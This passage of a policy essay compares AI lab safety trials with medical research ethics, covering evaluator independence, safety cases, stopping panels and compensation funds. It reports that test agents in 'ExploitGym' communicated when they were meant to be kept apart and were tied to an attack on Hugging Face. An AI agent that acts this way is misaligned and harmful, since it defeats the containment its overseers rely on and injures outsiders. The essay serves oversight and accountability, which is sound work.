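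Many safety researchers said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, the field has no standards for this work yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate.

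Another gap matters more for a field trial. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this kind of compliance is much of a trial monitor's job, because a stopping rule does little good if nobody outside the company knows whether staff obeyed it.

Financial ties and employees' fear of dismissal can also weaken outside evaluation. Anthropic says an evaluator needs independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. But it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. OpenAI has dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet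 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) or wrote publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

Both companies describe the evaluators' job as assessing and reporting, and the developer still decides whether to stop. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI itself paused its largest planned training run in August. OpenAI's nonprofit parent may have more authority than the evaluators, though it is not an outside board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the parent kept full control of safety and security decisions after the company restructured.

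### Safety cases as a reason to stop

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case could make stopping easier because it lists what has to remain true. Suppose the case for an agent trial rests on three claims: the agents can't communicate with each other, an alert will reach staff within five minutes of any attempt to leave the test, and staff can shut down every agent within ten minutes. If any claim turns out to be false, the case fails and the trial stops until the team repairs the case, without staff having to prove that the agents are dangerous. OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June that the agents in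 ExploitGym were communicating, so a case that depended on keeping them apart would have failed two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

A developer that judges its own case for a trial can talk itself into continuing, so someone independent needs to decide whether the case is good enough, both at the start and whenever new evidence arrives. The case also covers only the setting it describes, so a case for testing a monitor on 1% of users does not justify releasing it to everyone.

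The best available substitute for a medical board would be an outside panel that approves the safety case, sees the trial's results live and has a contract obliging the company to pause the trial when the panel says so. Its members would serve fixed terms, with their funding set aside beforehand so that the company couldn't punish an unwelcome decision. The panel would need much more information to oversee hundreds of agents than to oversee a 1% trial of a chat monitor. Embedded evaluators already have some of the access the panel would need, but they couldn't do its job without a contract that obliges the company to pause at their request.

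### Paying for injuries

Research ethics also covers who pays when a trial hurts someone. EU law requires countries to have compensation systems for people injured in drug trials. US rules generally require only that investigators tell participants whether compensation is available. There is also a precedent for compensating bystanders. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the Tuskegee study, according to SACHRP.

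Outsiders whom an agent attacks can usually show what they spent investigating the intrusion and replacing their passwords. Their main problem is getting reimbursed without a long dispute. Lawsuits come late. The Hugging Face attack took place in July, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

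People harmed by a chatbot trial may never be able to prove the cause. Suppose 100 people in the control group and 150 in an equally large monitored group come to serious harm, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor caused about 50 of the 150 cases, but nobody can tell which ones, so each of the 150 people has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by it. A court that requires proof that the monitor more likely than not caused the harm would reject all 150 claims, even though the company had injured about 50 people.

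A compensation fund could avoid this by paying without proof of fault. It might pay each of the 150 people a third of their losses, or the full amount if the sums were small. The company would set the money aside before the trial and publish the terms, including how outsiders can claim. An insurer that had to cover the fund would also have a reason to examine the safety plan.

Such a fund would be an adequate substitute where money can largely repair the harm, and a company could set one up without waiting for new science or new laws. It would not make a trial acceptable if the likely harm was a death, or a loss larger than the company and its insurer could pay.
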